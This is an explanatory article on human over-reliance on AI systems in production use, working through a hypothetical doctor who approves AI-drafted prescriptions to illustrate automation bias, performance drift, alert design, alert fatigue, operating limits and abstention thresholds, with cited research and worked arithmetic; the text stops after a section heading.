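# Over-reliance on AI systems in live use, declining performance, and the role of alerts and operating limits

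## What over-reliance, degradation, alerts and operating limits mean

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI output because the AI produced it, when the output is wrong or a person should have checked it. It matters most in production, where the system is used for real work rather than testing or training. The system's accuracy may also stall or fall after release. Two remedies are alerts, which flag probable errors, and operating limits, which state where and how a system may run.

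All four can occur in an ordinary general practice, as in this invented example. A doctor uses an AI system to handle requests for repeat prescriptions. The system reads each patient's record and drafts a reply with a medicine and a dose, which the doctor approves, edits or rejects. Nearly all the drafts are right. Over-reliance occurs when, after some weeks, she approves most of them at a glance, including one that continues a medicine the patient should have stopped. Degradation occurs when the practice takes on a nursing home, whose residents take more medicines at once than the patients in the developer's training data, and more of the drafts contain mistakes. An alert appears when a prescription combines two medicines that interact, and an operating limit stops the system from drafting anything for patients under 18.

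### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. The doctor may distrust the drafting system but approve its drafts because the waiting room is full, or think highly of it and still check every line. A survey of staff trust therefore cannot replace a record of which outputs staff accepted.

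Under-reliance is the opposite failure, where a person rejects an output that was right. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), which covers machines in general, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that the person must be able to tell right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well, but is only complying with it.

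Matching the overall acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is not enough either. In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) describe a widely accepted norm that an expert should follow an AI that is right 80% of the time in about 80% of cases. They object that the expert must also know which cases those are. Suppose 90 out of 100 drafts are right and the doctor rejects ten at random. Her acceptance rate is 90%, but on average she rejects nine good drafts and catches only one of the ten bad ones.

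### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The doctor shows it when she reads a proposed dose and then does not open the patient's record. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has been reliable so far. She shows it when she stops looking at the drafts in the "routine" folder because that folder has never caused a problem. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the two concepts overlap because both depend on where a person directs attention.

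The resulting errors are easier to observe than the states of mind behind them. A person makes a commission error by acting on wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with purpose-built prescribing software that could lead to both. Users made a commission error if they left out a safe medicine because of a false warning, and an omission error if they prescribed a harmful medicine without noticing the problem when the software gave no warning. With AI drafts, approving a wrong dose is a commission error, and overlooking an allergy because the draft left it out is an omission error.

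Researchers disagree about which errors count as automation bias and which as complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Lyell and colleagues place both errors under automation bias, as do Parasuraman and Manzey. Readers comparing studies therefore need to check which error each study counted rather than rely on the term it used.

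### Team accuracy: an example with 100 cases

Three numbers determine how often a person and an AI system together reach the right answer. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *q1* the person's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and *q0* the person's accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong. Then:

team accuracy = *a*·*q1* + (1 − *a*)·*q0*

The symbols *q0* and *q1* come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The sum weights each by how often its kind of case occurs. For a person working with the AI, *q0* is the error-catching rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the person corrects.

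In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the only possible answers are to continue a medicine or to stop it, and the AI answers 90 correctly.

| Who decides | Right, of the 90 where the AI is right | Right, of the 10 where the AI is wrong | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Doctor alone | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Doctor with AI | 88 | 2 | 90 |

For the assisted doctor, *q1* is 88/90 and *q0* is 2/10, so team accuracy is 0.9 × 88/90 + 0.1 × 2/10 = 0.90. Her average has risen by ten points. On the ten cases where the AI is wrong, however, she now reaches the right answer twice, where her unaided judgement would have reached it five times. The team also does no better than the AI alone. She corrects two of its errors and spoils two of its right answers, and a team beats its AI only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers:

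(1 − *a*)·*q0* > *a*·(1 − *q1*)

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls it "synergy" when a team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The doctor and her drafting system do not achieve this.

Shi and colleagues also illustrate the loss with a hypothetical perfect referee, who compares the AI's answer with the doctor's and picks the right one whenever either has it. With the unassisted doctor, the referee scores 95, which is the AI's 90 plus the five cases that only the doctor gets right. With the assisted doctor, the referee scores 92, so her answers have become less useful as a check on the AI even though they are more accurate.

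AI assistance can improve a doctor's average accuracy and still increase harm. It adds 13 right answers where the AI is right and loses three where it is wrong. If each of the three added errors does more than about 4.3 times (13 divided by 3) the harm of each of the 13 avoided errors, the doctor causes more harm with assistance than without it.

### How researchers measure reliance

Many experiments ask people to decide first, then show them the AI's advice, then let them revise. This lets researchers distinguish people who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it. Suppose the doctor goes through the same 100 cases in this way. Before she sees any advice, she disagrees with the AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on 15 of the 20, and she switches to its answer on 13 of those. It is wrong on the other five, and she switches on three of those. She keeps her answer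 on the 80 cases where she already agreed with the AI.

The cases of initial disagreement fall into the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists:

- correct AI reliance, a switch from a wrong answer to right advice (13 cases);
- incorrect self-reliance, holding to a wrong answer against right advice (2 cases);
- over-reliance, a switch from a right answer to wrong advice (3 cases);
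- correct self-reliance, holding to a right answer against wrong advice (2 cases).

The formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) give very different figures for the same behaviour when applied to these counts. The last row adds the error-catching rate for comparison.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers | 96/100 = 96% |
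| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 16/20 = 80% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | right final answers after disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 15/20 = 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance) | 13/15 = 87% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance) | 2/5 = 40% |
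| Error-catching rate | AI errors the person corrects ÷ all AI errors | 2/10 = 20% |

Agreement and switching rates measure how much a person follows the AI, but not whether following it was right. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance take correctness into account, but they leave out the five cases in which the doctor and the AI made the same mistake from the start. Raees and Papangelis contrast this method with a traditional one that counts every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The doctor over-relied eight times by the traditional count and three times by the newer one. The newer count better shows how the advice affected her judgement, but the traditional count better reflects the patient's interest because all eight errors reached the pharmacy.

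The denominator matters as much. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe the most common experimental measure as the number of wrong suggestions a person accepts, divided by all cases. The doctor accepted 80% of the wrong advice she received, but her score on this measure is 8%, which sounds harmless.

All these measures need an answer key and a clear moment of decision. Work with large language models (LLMs), the systems that generate text for chatbots and drafting tools, often has neither. A drafted letter can be partly right, and a user may reject its wording but keep its reasoning, or revise it with the system until nobody can tell who contributed which idea. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose measuring other things, such as how much of a draft survives into the final text, how often users open the sources, and how they respond to errors that researchers have planted. An approval rate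 alone is weak evidence of over-reliance. If the doctor sends 95% of drafts unedited, her practice can find out whether she over-relies on them only by planting errors or auditing a sample afterwards. For judgements with no verifiable answer, Mikhaylova and colleagues would instead examine the person's reasoning and ask whether they weighed information beyond the AI's suggestion.

### How performance stalls or declines after release

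Before release, a developer measures accuracy for one system, on one set of cases and with one group of users, and any of these can later change.

- The inputs change. The nursing-home residents differ from the patients in the training data, so the same model makes more mistakes. It may give no sign of this: *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a usually reliable system that receives unfamiliar input and continues to make a confident, wrong prediction.
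- The right answers change. A health authority lowers the recommended dose of a medicine. The patients and their records are the same as last month, and a draft that was right then is now wrong.
- The product around the model changes. The supplier replaces the model, rewrites its standing instructions, or alters which parts of the record the software sends to it. A new screen layout that hides the allergy list belongs here too, even though the model itself is untouched.
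- The person changes. The doctor checks less than she did at first, or after two years of approving drafts can no longer work out a difficult dose unaided. Such a loss of ability is deskilling.

Drift is the usual word for changes in an AI system, its inputs or the right answers that alter its accuracy, but it does not cover changes in the user. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular instance, from over-dependence, a lasting habit of using the machine in place of one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling.

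In the formula, drift typically lowers *a*, while reduced checking and deskilling lower *q0*, and each decline makes the other more harmful. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the assisted doctor still catches 20% of its errors. Team accuracy then falls from 90% to about 82%. Had she still caught half of the AI's errors, it would have fallen from 93% to about 88%. The team loses *q1* − *q0* of a point for every point of accuracy that the AI loses, so when a person rarely catches errors, the team's accuracy falls by nearly as much as the AI's.

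By the same arithmetic, team accuracy can stay flat when the system improves. Suppose a doctor catches half the errors of a 90% accurate system, and team accuracy is 93%. An update raises the system's accuracy to 95%, and in response she stops checking for errors. If *q1* stays the same and *q0* falls to zero, team accuracy is still about 93%, so patients see no improvement even though the supplier can truthfully report a better model.

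### What an alert is

An alert is an unprompted signal that the person or the machine has probably made an error. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, for example, a user enters a prescription into software that displays a general warning, followed by the details, if it detects a possible error. The user can remove the medicine, or override the alert by entering a reason. A link leads to a drug reference where the user can check whether the warning is correct.

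This alert concerns a human error, but alerts can also concern the AI system itself. Gaube and colleagues mention an automated warning to the people who oversee an AI system when key measures move outside their acceptable range. In the doctor's practice, such a warning might appear when the share of drafts that staff correct doubles within a week.

An alert is itself automated advice, so it can be wrong or fail to appear when an error occurs. Its positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real error. If five of 20 alerts point to real errors, the value is 25%. Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to all alerts, which may occur when people keep receiving ones that need no action. The term also applies to approval prompts, which some systems display to request permission before they act.

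### What an operating limit is

Operating limits are the stated conditions, tasks and permissions within which a system may be used. The drafting system, for example, might be limited to repeat prescriptions for adult patients and need a doctor's approval before it sends any message to a pharmacy. In automated driving, the conditions in which a system is designed to work are called its operational design domain.

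A limit also needs a fallback. When the system reaches the limit, it may stop, switch to a safer mode or hand the case to a person. Declining to answer or handing over a case is called abstention. The trigger can be a fixed rule, such as one based on the patient's age, or the system's own estimate that it is likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that a handover is safe only if the person is aware enough of the situation to take control. A doctor who receives a case with no note of why the system stopped has to start from the beginning.

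An alert about a wrong draft is meant to raise *q0*, but it works only if the doctor responds to it well. A limit can instead raise *a* by excluding cases the system handles badly. Suppose six of the AI's ten errors fall among ten patients with kidney disease, and the practice stops using the system for those patients. The system is then right on 86 of the remaining 90 cases, or about 96%, but the doctor has to work out the ten excluded patients' prescriptions herself.

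## Theory: why people stop checking, and when an alert helps

Checking an AI system's output takes time, and most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong. One explanation of over-reliance is that people sensibly skip checks to save effort. Other explanations are that human attention is limited, that trust no longer matches what the system can do, or that people make mistakes in reasoning about probability. These explanations imply different remedies, and they differ on whether a person who tries harder will catch more errors.

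### When a check is worth its cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) sets out the cost-benefit account. It uses the idea from behavioural economics that people are "satisficers", who put in enough effort for an acceptable result rather than the best possible one. Users can verify an AI's answer, which takes effort, or accept it, which takes almost none, and they choose whichever seems to offer more benefit for the effort. If so, designers can reduce over-reliance by making verification easier, for example with an explanation that makes a mistake obvious.

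The doctor in the earlier example faces this choice with every draft. Suppose that the drafting system now errs in 5% of cases. Checking a draft against the patient's record takes her 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors. An error that she misses costs 60 minutes later, in phone calls, a corrected prescription and an extra appointment. If *p* is the chance that a draft is wrong, a check saves on average

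*p* × 0.8 × 60 = 48*p* minutes

and costs 3 minutes, so it pays only if *p* exceeds 3/48, or 6.25%. At 5%, the average saving is 2.4 minutes. If she checks 100 drafts, she spends 300 minutes on the checks and another 60 on the one error they miss. If she checks none, the five errors cost her 300 minutes. On these figures, skipping the checks is reasonable.

The threshold moves with her circumstances. On a busy morning, 3 minutes of checking may delay other work worth 6 minutes, which doubles the threshold to 12.5%. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) object for this reason to systems that use only the AI's confidence to decide which cases a person should review, because such systems assume the reviewer's capacity never changes. Their example is a sailor who watches a submarine's cybersecurity display. His workload peaks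 when an intrusion would do the most damage. They propose estimating workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby, and present this as an untested hypothesis.

### Limits of attention

The cost-benefit account depends on people being able to check well once they decide to. Bainbridge (1983) doubted this in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated the work because they considered operators unreliable. The operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and also had to monitor the automated system.

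Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm should watch for unlikely faults. But operators would not notice if the alarm failed, because they stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. By the same reasoning, the doctor's click on "approve" is poor evidence that she read the draft.

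Researchers still disagree about why vigilance fades. Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) call the decline in detection robust in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, and suggest that the rarity of targets may be a key factor. One theory holds that monitoring uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them, so they become less able to tell a signal from its background. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that the decline may have several other causes, and that the usual measures of this ability are biased because most vigilance tasks produce so few false alarms. Fraulini (2017) replies in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al* that Thomson and colleagues overlooked important parts of the existing theory. The right remedy depends on the cause, since rest breaks should help a doctor whose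 resources have run out but may do little for one who has become less inclined to suspect an error.

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to attention, and put more weight on competing tasks. Drawing on that review and related work, Conklin and colleagues say that reliable automation lulls an operator who has several things to do. The effect is stronger when the workload is heavier and when the machine's reliability is constant rather than varying. On this view, the doctor misses the wrong dose because her attention is on the telephone and the waiting room. Mikhaylova and colleagues recount that early researchers on complacency tried to calculate how much attention is enough, using a theorem from signal processing that gives how often one must sample a changing signal to follow it. By that standard, an operator who looks often enough but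 still misses a fault is unlucky rather than complacent.

Bainbridge also expected people to lose the ability to check. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall, and they develop it only by acting and seeing the results. She feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might therefore need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) defines an irony in her sense as a solution that makes the problem worse, and extends the idea to training, procedures and design.

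Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The user has to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell et al. also warn of a feedback loop, since developers commonly train such systems on human feedback and training may therefore reinforce the effects of poor oversight.

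### Trust that does not match the system

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People tend to rely on automation they trust, especially when it is too complex to understand fully. Lack of time and the effort of using the machine can also affect reliance, so the theory is consistent with the doctor weighing such factors.

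Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the system's capability. The doctor overtrusts if she believes that 2% of drafts are wrong when 5% are.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor if the error rate could rise from 5% to 20% and barely change her opinion.
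- Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. It is low if she trusts all drafts equally although those for kidney patients are worse, or if she judges this week's drafts by last year's record.

Drift is therefore especially dangerous for someone whose trust has low resolution and low temporal specificity. Lee and See recommend telling users how the automation performs, how it works and what its designers built it for. Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile.

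A tendency to trust is different from misplaced trust. Lee and See report a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

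According to Parasuraman and Riley, how well people monitor automation depends on their workload, on the machine's reliability and consistency, and on how clearly it displays its state. They call it "abuse" when designers or managers automate tasks without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. If the doctor misses errors because the practice gives her 200 drafts to approve between appointments, whoever planned her day is largely at fault.

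### Why people override reliable systems

People can also intervene too much in very reliable systems. When an AI is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 article by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, suggests that this happens because people underestimate the AI, trust human judgement more, and want to contribute to a decision for which they are responsible. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on how people work with automation, cites a laboratory experiment that fits this explanation. When automation greatly exceeded people's own abilities, they felt they contributed too little, and so might intervene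 more often than necessary.

The doctor improves on the AI only if she corrects more drafts than she spoils, and a very good system gives her few errors to correct. If the AI were right on 99 of 100 drafts, she could correct only one, and spoiling a single good draft would cancel that gain. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) concludes that people who cannot tell when the advice is bad would do better to accept it routinely or ignore it routinely than to weigh it case by case.

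### Where the explanations disagree

| Explanation | What goes wrong with the drafts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | A check costs the doctor more than it saves her | Quicker checks, or a higher cost to her for missed errors |
| Vigilance (Bainbridge) | Errors are too rare to hold her attention | Automatic alarms and regular practice |
| Divided attention (Parasuraman and Manzey) | Other tasks compete with the draft | A lighter workload while she reviews |
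| Trust (Lee and See) | Her trust exceeds the system's capability | Information about what the system does well and badly |
| Needless overriding (In-Mind) | She rejects drafts that were right | Information about when the AI is likely to be wrong |

Raising the stakes would distinguish two of these explanations. If the doctor had to pay for each error she missed, the cost-benefit account predicts that she would check more and catch more. Bainbridge's argument predicts that she would try harder but still miss rare errors in a long session. Workload would distinguish two others. She should miss errors on busy mornings if the cause is divided attention, and during long, uneventful reviews if the cause is declining vigilance.

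The theories conflict most over what happens as an AI improves. The complacency theory predicts that people catch a smaller share of its remaining errors, while In-Mind's argument predicts that they spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones. Both can happen in the same medical practice if a doctor approves the AI's routine drafts at a glance and rewrites those she has strong opinions about.

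### Whether over-reliance is rational

The cost-benefit account implies that some apparent over-reliance is rational. The doctor who skips checks at a 5% error rate will approve some wrong drafts, but checking every draft would be a greater burden to her than those errors. This reasoning holds only if she knows the error rate and bears the consequences of missed errors herself.

Even a small misjudgment of the error rate could make skipping the checks the wrong choice. If the rate is 10%, she loses 600 minutes per 100 drafts by checking nothing and 420 by checking everything (300 for the checks and 120 for the two errors they miss). Once she has stopped checking, she learns that the rate has changed only from errors that come back to her. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the minutes it saves on that draft, because it helps her keep her estimate up to date.

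People may reason well from a wrong estimate of a system's accuracy. *Aided decision processes in dynamic events* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants largely followed normative decision rules, but applied them to the accuracy they perceived, which was not necessarily the actual accuracy. Telling people the true figure does not guarantee that they will follow the system. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a fraud-detection task with a support system. They told some that it was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable and told others nothing, and only those who heard 100% followed it systematically. Following a system selectively is not irrational in itself, since a person may be able to spot the bad advice.

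An average error rate can also mislead. Suppose a tenth of the drafts concern patients with kidney disease, and 23% of these are wrong, compared with 3% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the doctor should check every draft for a kidney patient and can skip the others. Even by her own standard for when checking is worthwhile, she would be wrong to skip all checks because "the system is 95% accurate".

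The condition about losses fails more seriously, because the 60 minutes cover the work of correcting an error but not the harm to the patient. If that harm brings the total to the equivalent of 600 minutes, a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds 0.625%, and the doctor should check every draft. If a colleague deals with most of the consequences and she loses only 20 minutes per error, her own threshold rises to 18.75%. It can then be rational for her to skip checks that her patients would want her to make. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add a moral objection that applies however much time is saved. They argue that in high-stakes decisions, this kind of deference interferes with a person's duty to exercise human judgement and with their autonomy.

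Mikhaylova and colleagues reject the idea that over-reliance is rational and model it as base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. In their example, taken from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a recruiter predicts from a good CV that a manager will stay for three years, without asking how many managers in that field do. A user over-relies in the same way by treating the AI's suggestion as all the evidence. The researchers add that people who learn that evidence is weak tend to keep the same prediction with less confidence, when they should move it towards the base rate. If this is right, telling the doctor that the system is less reliable than she thought might make her less sure without changing what she approves.

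Loss of skill can keep her from checking even when the AI gets worse. Suppose that after two years of light checking, her checks find only 40% of errors. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile then doubles to 12.5%. If the AI's error rate rises to 10%, skipping the checks is still the better choice by this measure, although the AI now makes twice as many errors. The cost-benefit account therefore explains well why people skip routine checks, but skipping them is justified only where people know the current error rate for that kind of case and bear the consequences themselves.

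### How an alert helps, and how drift undermines it

An alert can make checking worthwhile by directing it to the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose the practice adds software that raises an alert on 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong, and the software raises an alert on 40 of those and on 95 of the 950 right ones. A draft with an alert therefore has about a 30% chance of being wrong (40 out of 135), compared with 5% for all drafts and about 1.2% for drafts without an alert (10 out of 865). The doctor should check every draft with an alert and can approve the rest without checking them.

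This policy takes her 1,485 minutes per 1,000 drafts, including the time spent on errors that get through. Checking nothing would take 3,000 minutes and checking everything 3,600. But the policy saves time partly by leaving 18 errors uncorrected, compared with 10 if she checks everything. If an error does 600 minutes' worth of harm, even the drafts without alerts are worth checking. Much of the benefit comes from the drafts she no longer has to read. Vu and colleagues describe the same effect in their review, where people who know that a system will report critical situations can give their attention to other tasks.

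Drift could then double the AI's error rate to 10% and halve the alert's sensitivity, the share of errors that trigger it, to 40%. This could happen if the practice takes on patients whose records both the AI and the alert software handle less accurately. In this example, the alert still fires on 10% of correct drafts.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 100 |
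| Alerts on wrong drafts | 40 | 40 |
| Alerts on right drafts | 95 | 90 |
| Chance of error after an alert | 30% | 31% |
| Chance of error without an alert | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Errors left if she checks only drafts with alerts | 18 | 68 |

The chance of error when there is no alert is now above 6.25%, so it no longer makes sense for her to trust the absence of one. Checking everything would take her 4,200 minutes, compared with 4,470 under her old policy. Either change alone would have left the chance of error without an alert below 6.25%, at about 2.4% with only the higher error rate and about 3.4% with only the weaker alert.

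The doctor can hardly notice this from the alerts. Their number has fallen only from 135 to 130, and about three in ten still point to a real error, yet nearly four times as many errors get through. To notice the change, she has to check some drafts that have no alert. In a sample of 100 of these, she would expect to find about one error before the drift and five or six after it. Similarly, the design that Conklin and colleagues propose keeps every case the system handles without the operator for later audit, and sends a sample of cases for compulsory human review.

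Bainbridge anticipated much of this problem when she suggested that operators might need "alarms on alarms" and warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* studies the opposite case, in which people have to infer a loss of reliability from a few partly random errors. The randomness alone makes this hard, since about a quarter of 20-draft batches contain two or more errors when the error rate is 5%, and about an eighth contain none when it is 10%.

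### Why rare errors make most alerts false

Most of the doctor's alerts are false even though the software catches 80% of errors, because right drafts greatly outnumber wrong ones. Mikhaylova and colleagues write the relevant rule of probability, Bayes' rule, in the terms that developers use to describe a model. When the event is an error and the evidence is an alert, it gives the positive predictive value:

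positive predictive value = (*r* × *p*) ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *r* is recall (also called sensitivity), the share of errors that trigger an alert; *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that trigger one; and *p* is the base rate of errors. For the doctor before drift, the formula gives 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%.

The same formula shows how base-rate neglect leads people to misread an alert. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two forms of this neglect. A doctor who confuses the share of errors that trigger alerts with the share of alerts that flag real errors will think a flagged draft has an 80% chance of being wrong. If she assumes that right and wrong drafts are equally common, she will put the chance at 89%. Either way, she may reject good drafts because of an alert that is usually false.

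With the alert's recall and false-positive rate unchanged, a better AI makes the alert less informative:

| AI's error rate | True alerts per 10,000 drafts | False alerts per 10,000 drafts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 995 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Below an error rate of about 0.8%, the positive predictive value falls under the doctor's threshold of 6.25%, and answering an alert is no longer worthwhile for her. To restore the predictive value to 30% at an error rate of 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 1%. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings precede a real collision, even when the system detects most hazards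 and has a low false-alarm rate.

Developers can reduce false alerts by requiring stronger evidence before an alert fires, but the system then misses more errors. Parasuraman and Riley attribute many false alarms to designers who set this threshold without considering how common the event is. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low. An alarm that misses almost nothing may therefore be worse in use than one that misses more errors but gives fewer false alarms.

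### Why repeated false alerts reduce response

An alert that is usually false can still be worth answering. With a threshold of 6.25%, the doctor should accept up to 15 false alerts for every true one. People often stop responding well before that point, a pattern known as the cry-wolf effect.

People stop checking partly because experience teaches them to. Conklin and colleagues describe an operator who comes to believe that the display is noise. They call this inference rational after a long run of false alarms, but catastrophic when a real one arrives. They cite studies of clinical settings in which between 85% and 99.4% of alarms were invalid. By the doctor's threshold, alarms would be worth answering at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end. The stakes are different for hospital alarms, but the comparison shows that alerts can be worth checking even when most are false.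 Once the doctor dismisses alerts unread, she no longer finds out which ones were true, so she may not change her mind if the software improves.

People may also respond to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* set out to measure the cry-wolf effect with 138 students, who faced alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while doing a demanding task. A doctor who matched would check about three in ten of her alerts and catch about 10 of the 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000, compared with 32 if she checked every alert. The cost-benefit account cannot explain this behaviour, because every alert has the same 30% chance of being true and is worth checking.

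Overload is a different cause of alert fatigue. Conklin and colleagues argue that people can hold only a few items in mind, and that performance collapses when demands exceed this limit. A doctor who has learned to distrust the alerts needs a larger share of them to be true, but an overloaded doctor needs fewer alerts, because even perfectly accurate ones could be too many.

Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for when users of AI agents approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention. A prompt that appears before every action doesn't help users tell right actions from wrong ones. If the doctor's software asked "Are you sure?" before sending each draft, the chance of error would remain 5%, below her threshold for checking, so by her own standard she would be right to just approve it. Like an alert, a prompt that appears only for riskier actions can signal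 a higher chance of error.

### Abstention and its threshold

An alert leaves the AI's answer in place for a person to check, while abstention leaves the whole case to the person. In-Mind describes a form of abstention in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and the user tends to struggle with similar cases, but passes the case to the user when it is unsure or the user is especially good at such cases.

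The usual form of abstention relies on a confidence score, a number that the system attaches to each answer. The system answers if the score is at least a threshold *t*, and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe the result:

- coverage = cases with a score of at least *t* ÷ all cases
- error among answered cases = wrong answers with a score of at least *t* ÷ all answers with a score of at least *t*

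Raising the threshold never increases coverage. It reduces the error rate among answered cases only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Suppose the practice sets a threshold that withholds either 100 or 300 of the 1,000 drafts. The table compares a score that separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well with a score unrelated to correctness.

| Drafts answered | Wrong drafts left: useful score | Error among answered | Wrong drafts left: useless score | Error among answered |
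|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| 900 | 25 | 2.8% | 45 | 5% |
| 700 | 10 | 1.4% | 35 | 5% |

With the useful score, the first 100 handovers remove 25 errors and the next 200 remove only 15, so removing each further error takes the doctor more work. With the useless score, she writes up to 300 replies herself and the remaining drafts are as unreliable as before.

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still fail to distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. If 95% of a system's drafts were right and it attached 95% confidence to every one, its scores would match its overall error rate, but no threshold could pick out the wrong drafts. For many models the score comes from the softmax function, which converts the model's raw outputs into numbers that add up to one. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that people commonly interpret such a number as a probability. The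 practice would need to test on its own cases whether the score behaves like a probability and whether right answers score higher than wrong ones.

The best threshold also depends on how much time a handover takes. Suppose the doctor takes 10 minutes to write a reply from scratch and makes no errors. Checking a draft takes 3 minutes, and if each missed error counts as 60 lost minutes, the errors that the check misses add an average of 12*p* minutes. A handover then takes less time than a check only if *p*, the chance of error, exceeds 58%, so an alert is the better remedy for most doubtful drafts. If a missed error counts as 600 lost minutes, the threshold falls to about 6%, and handing over doubtful cases makes much more sense.

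Drift can make the threshold unreliable as well as make the AI less accurate. A developer who chooses *t* from last year's cases assumes that the scores will continue to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the system drafts replies for the nursing home's residents with high confidence but the wrong dose, those drafts pass the threshold. The error rate among answered cases may rise without coverage falling, and the practice will find out only by checking a sample of the answers that passed.

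## Experiments: do people catch the AI's mistakes?

In an experiment, unlike in most workplaces, researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can count how many of those errors people catch and compare the result with how people do alone. In several recent experiments, people with an AI were more accurate overall than people without one, but less accurate on the cases where the AI was wrong.

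### Average accuracy of people working with AI

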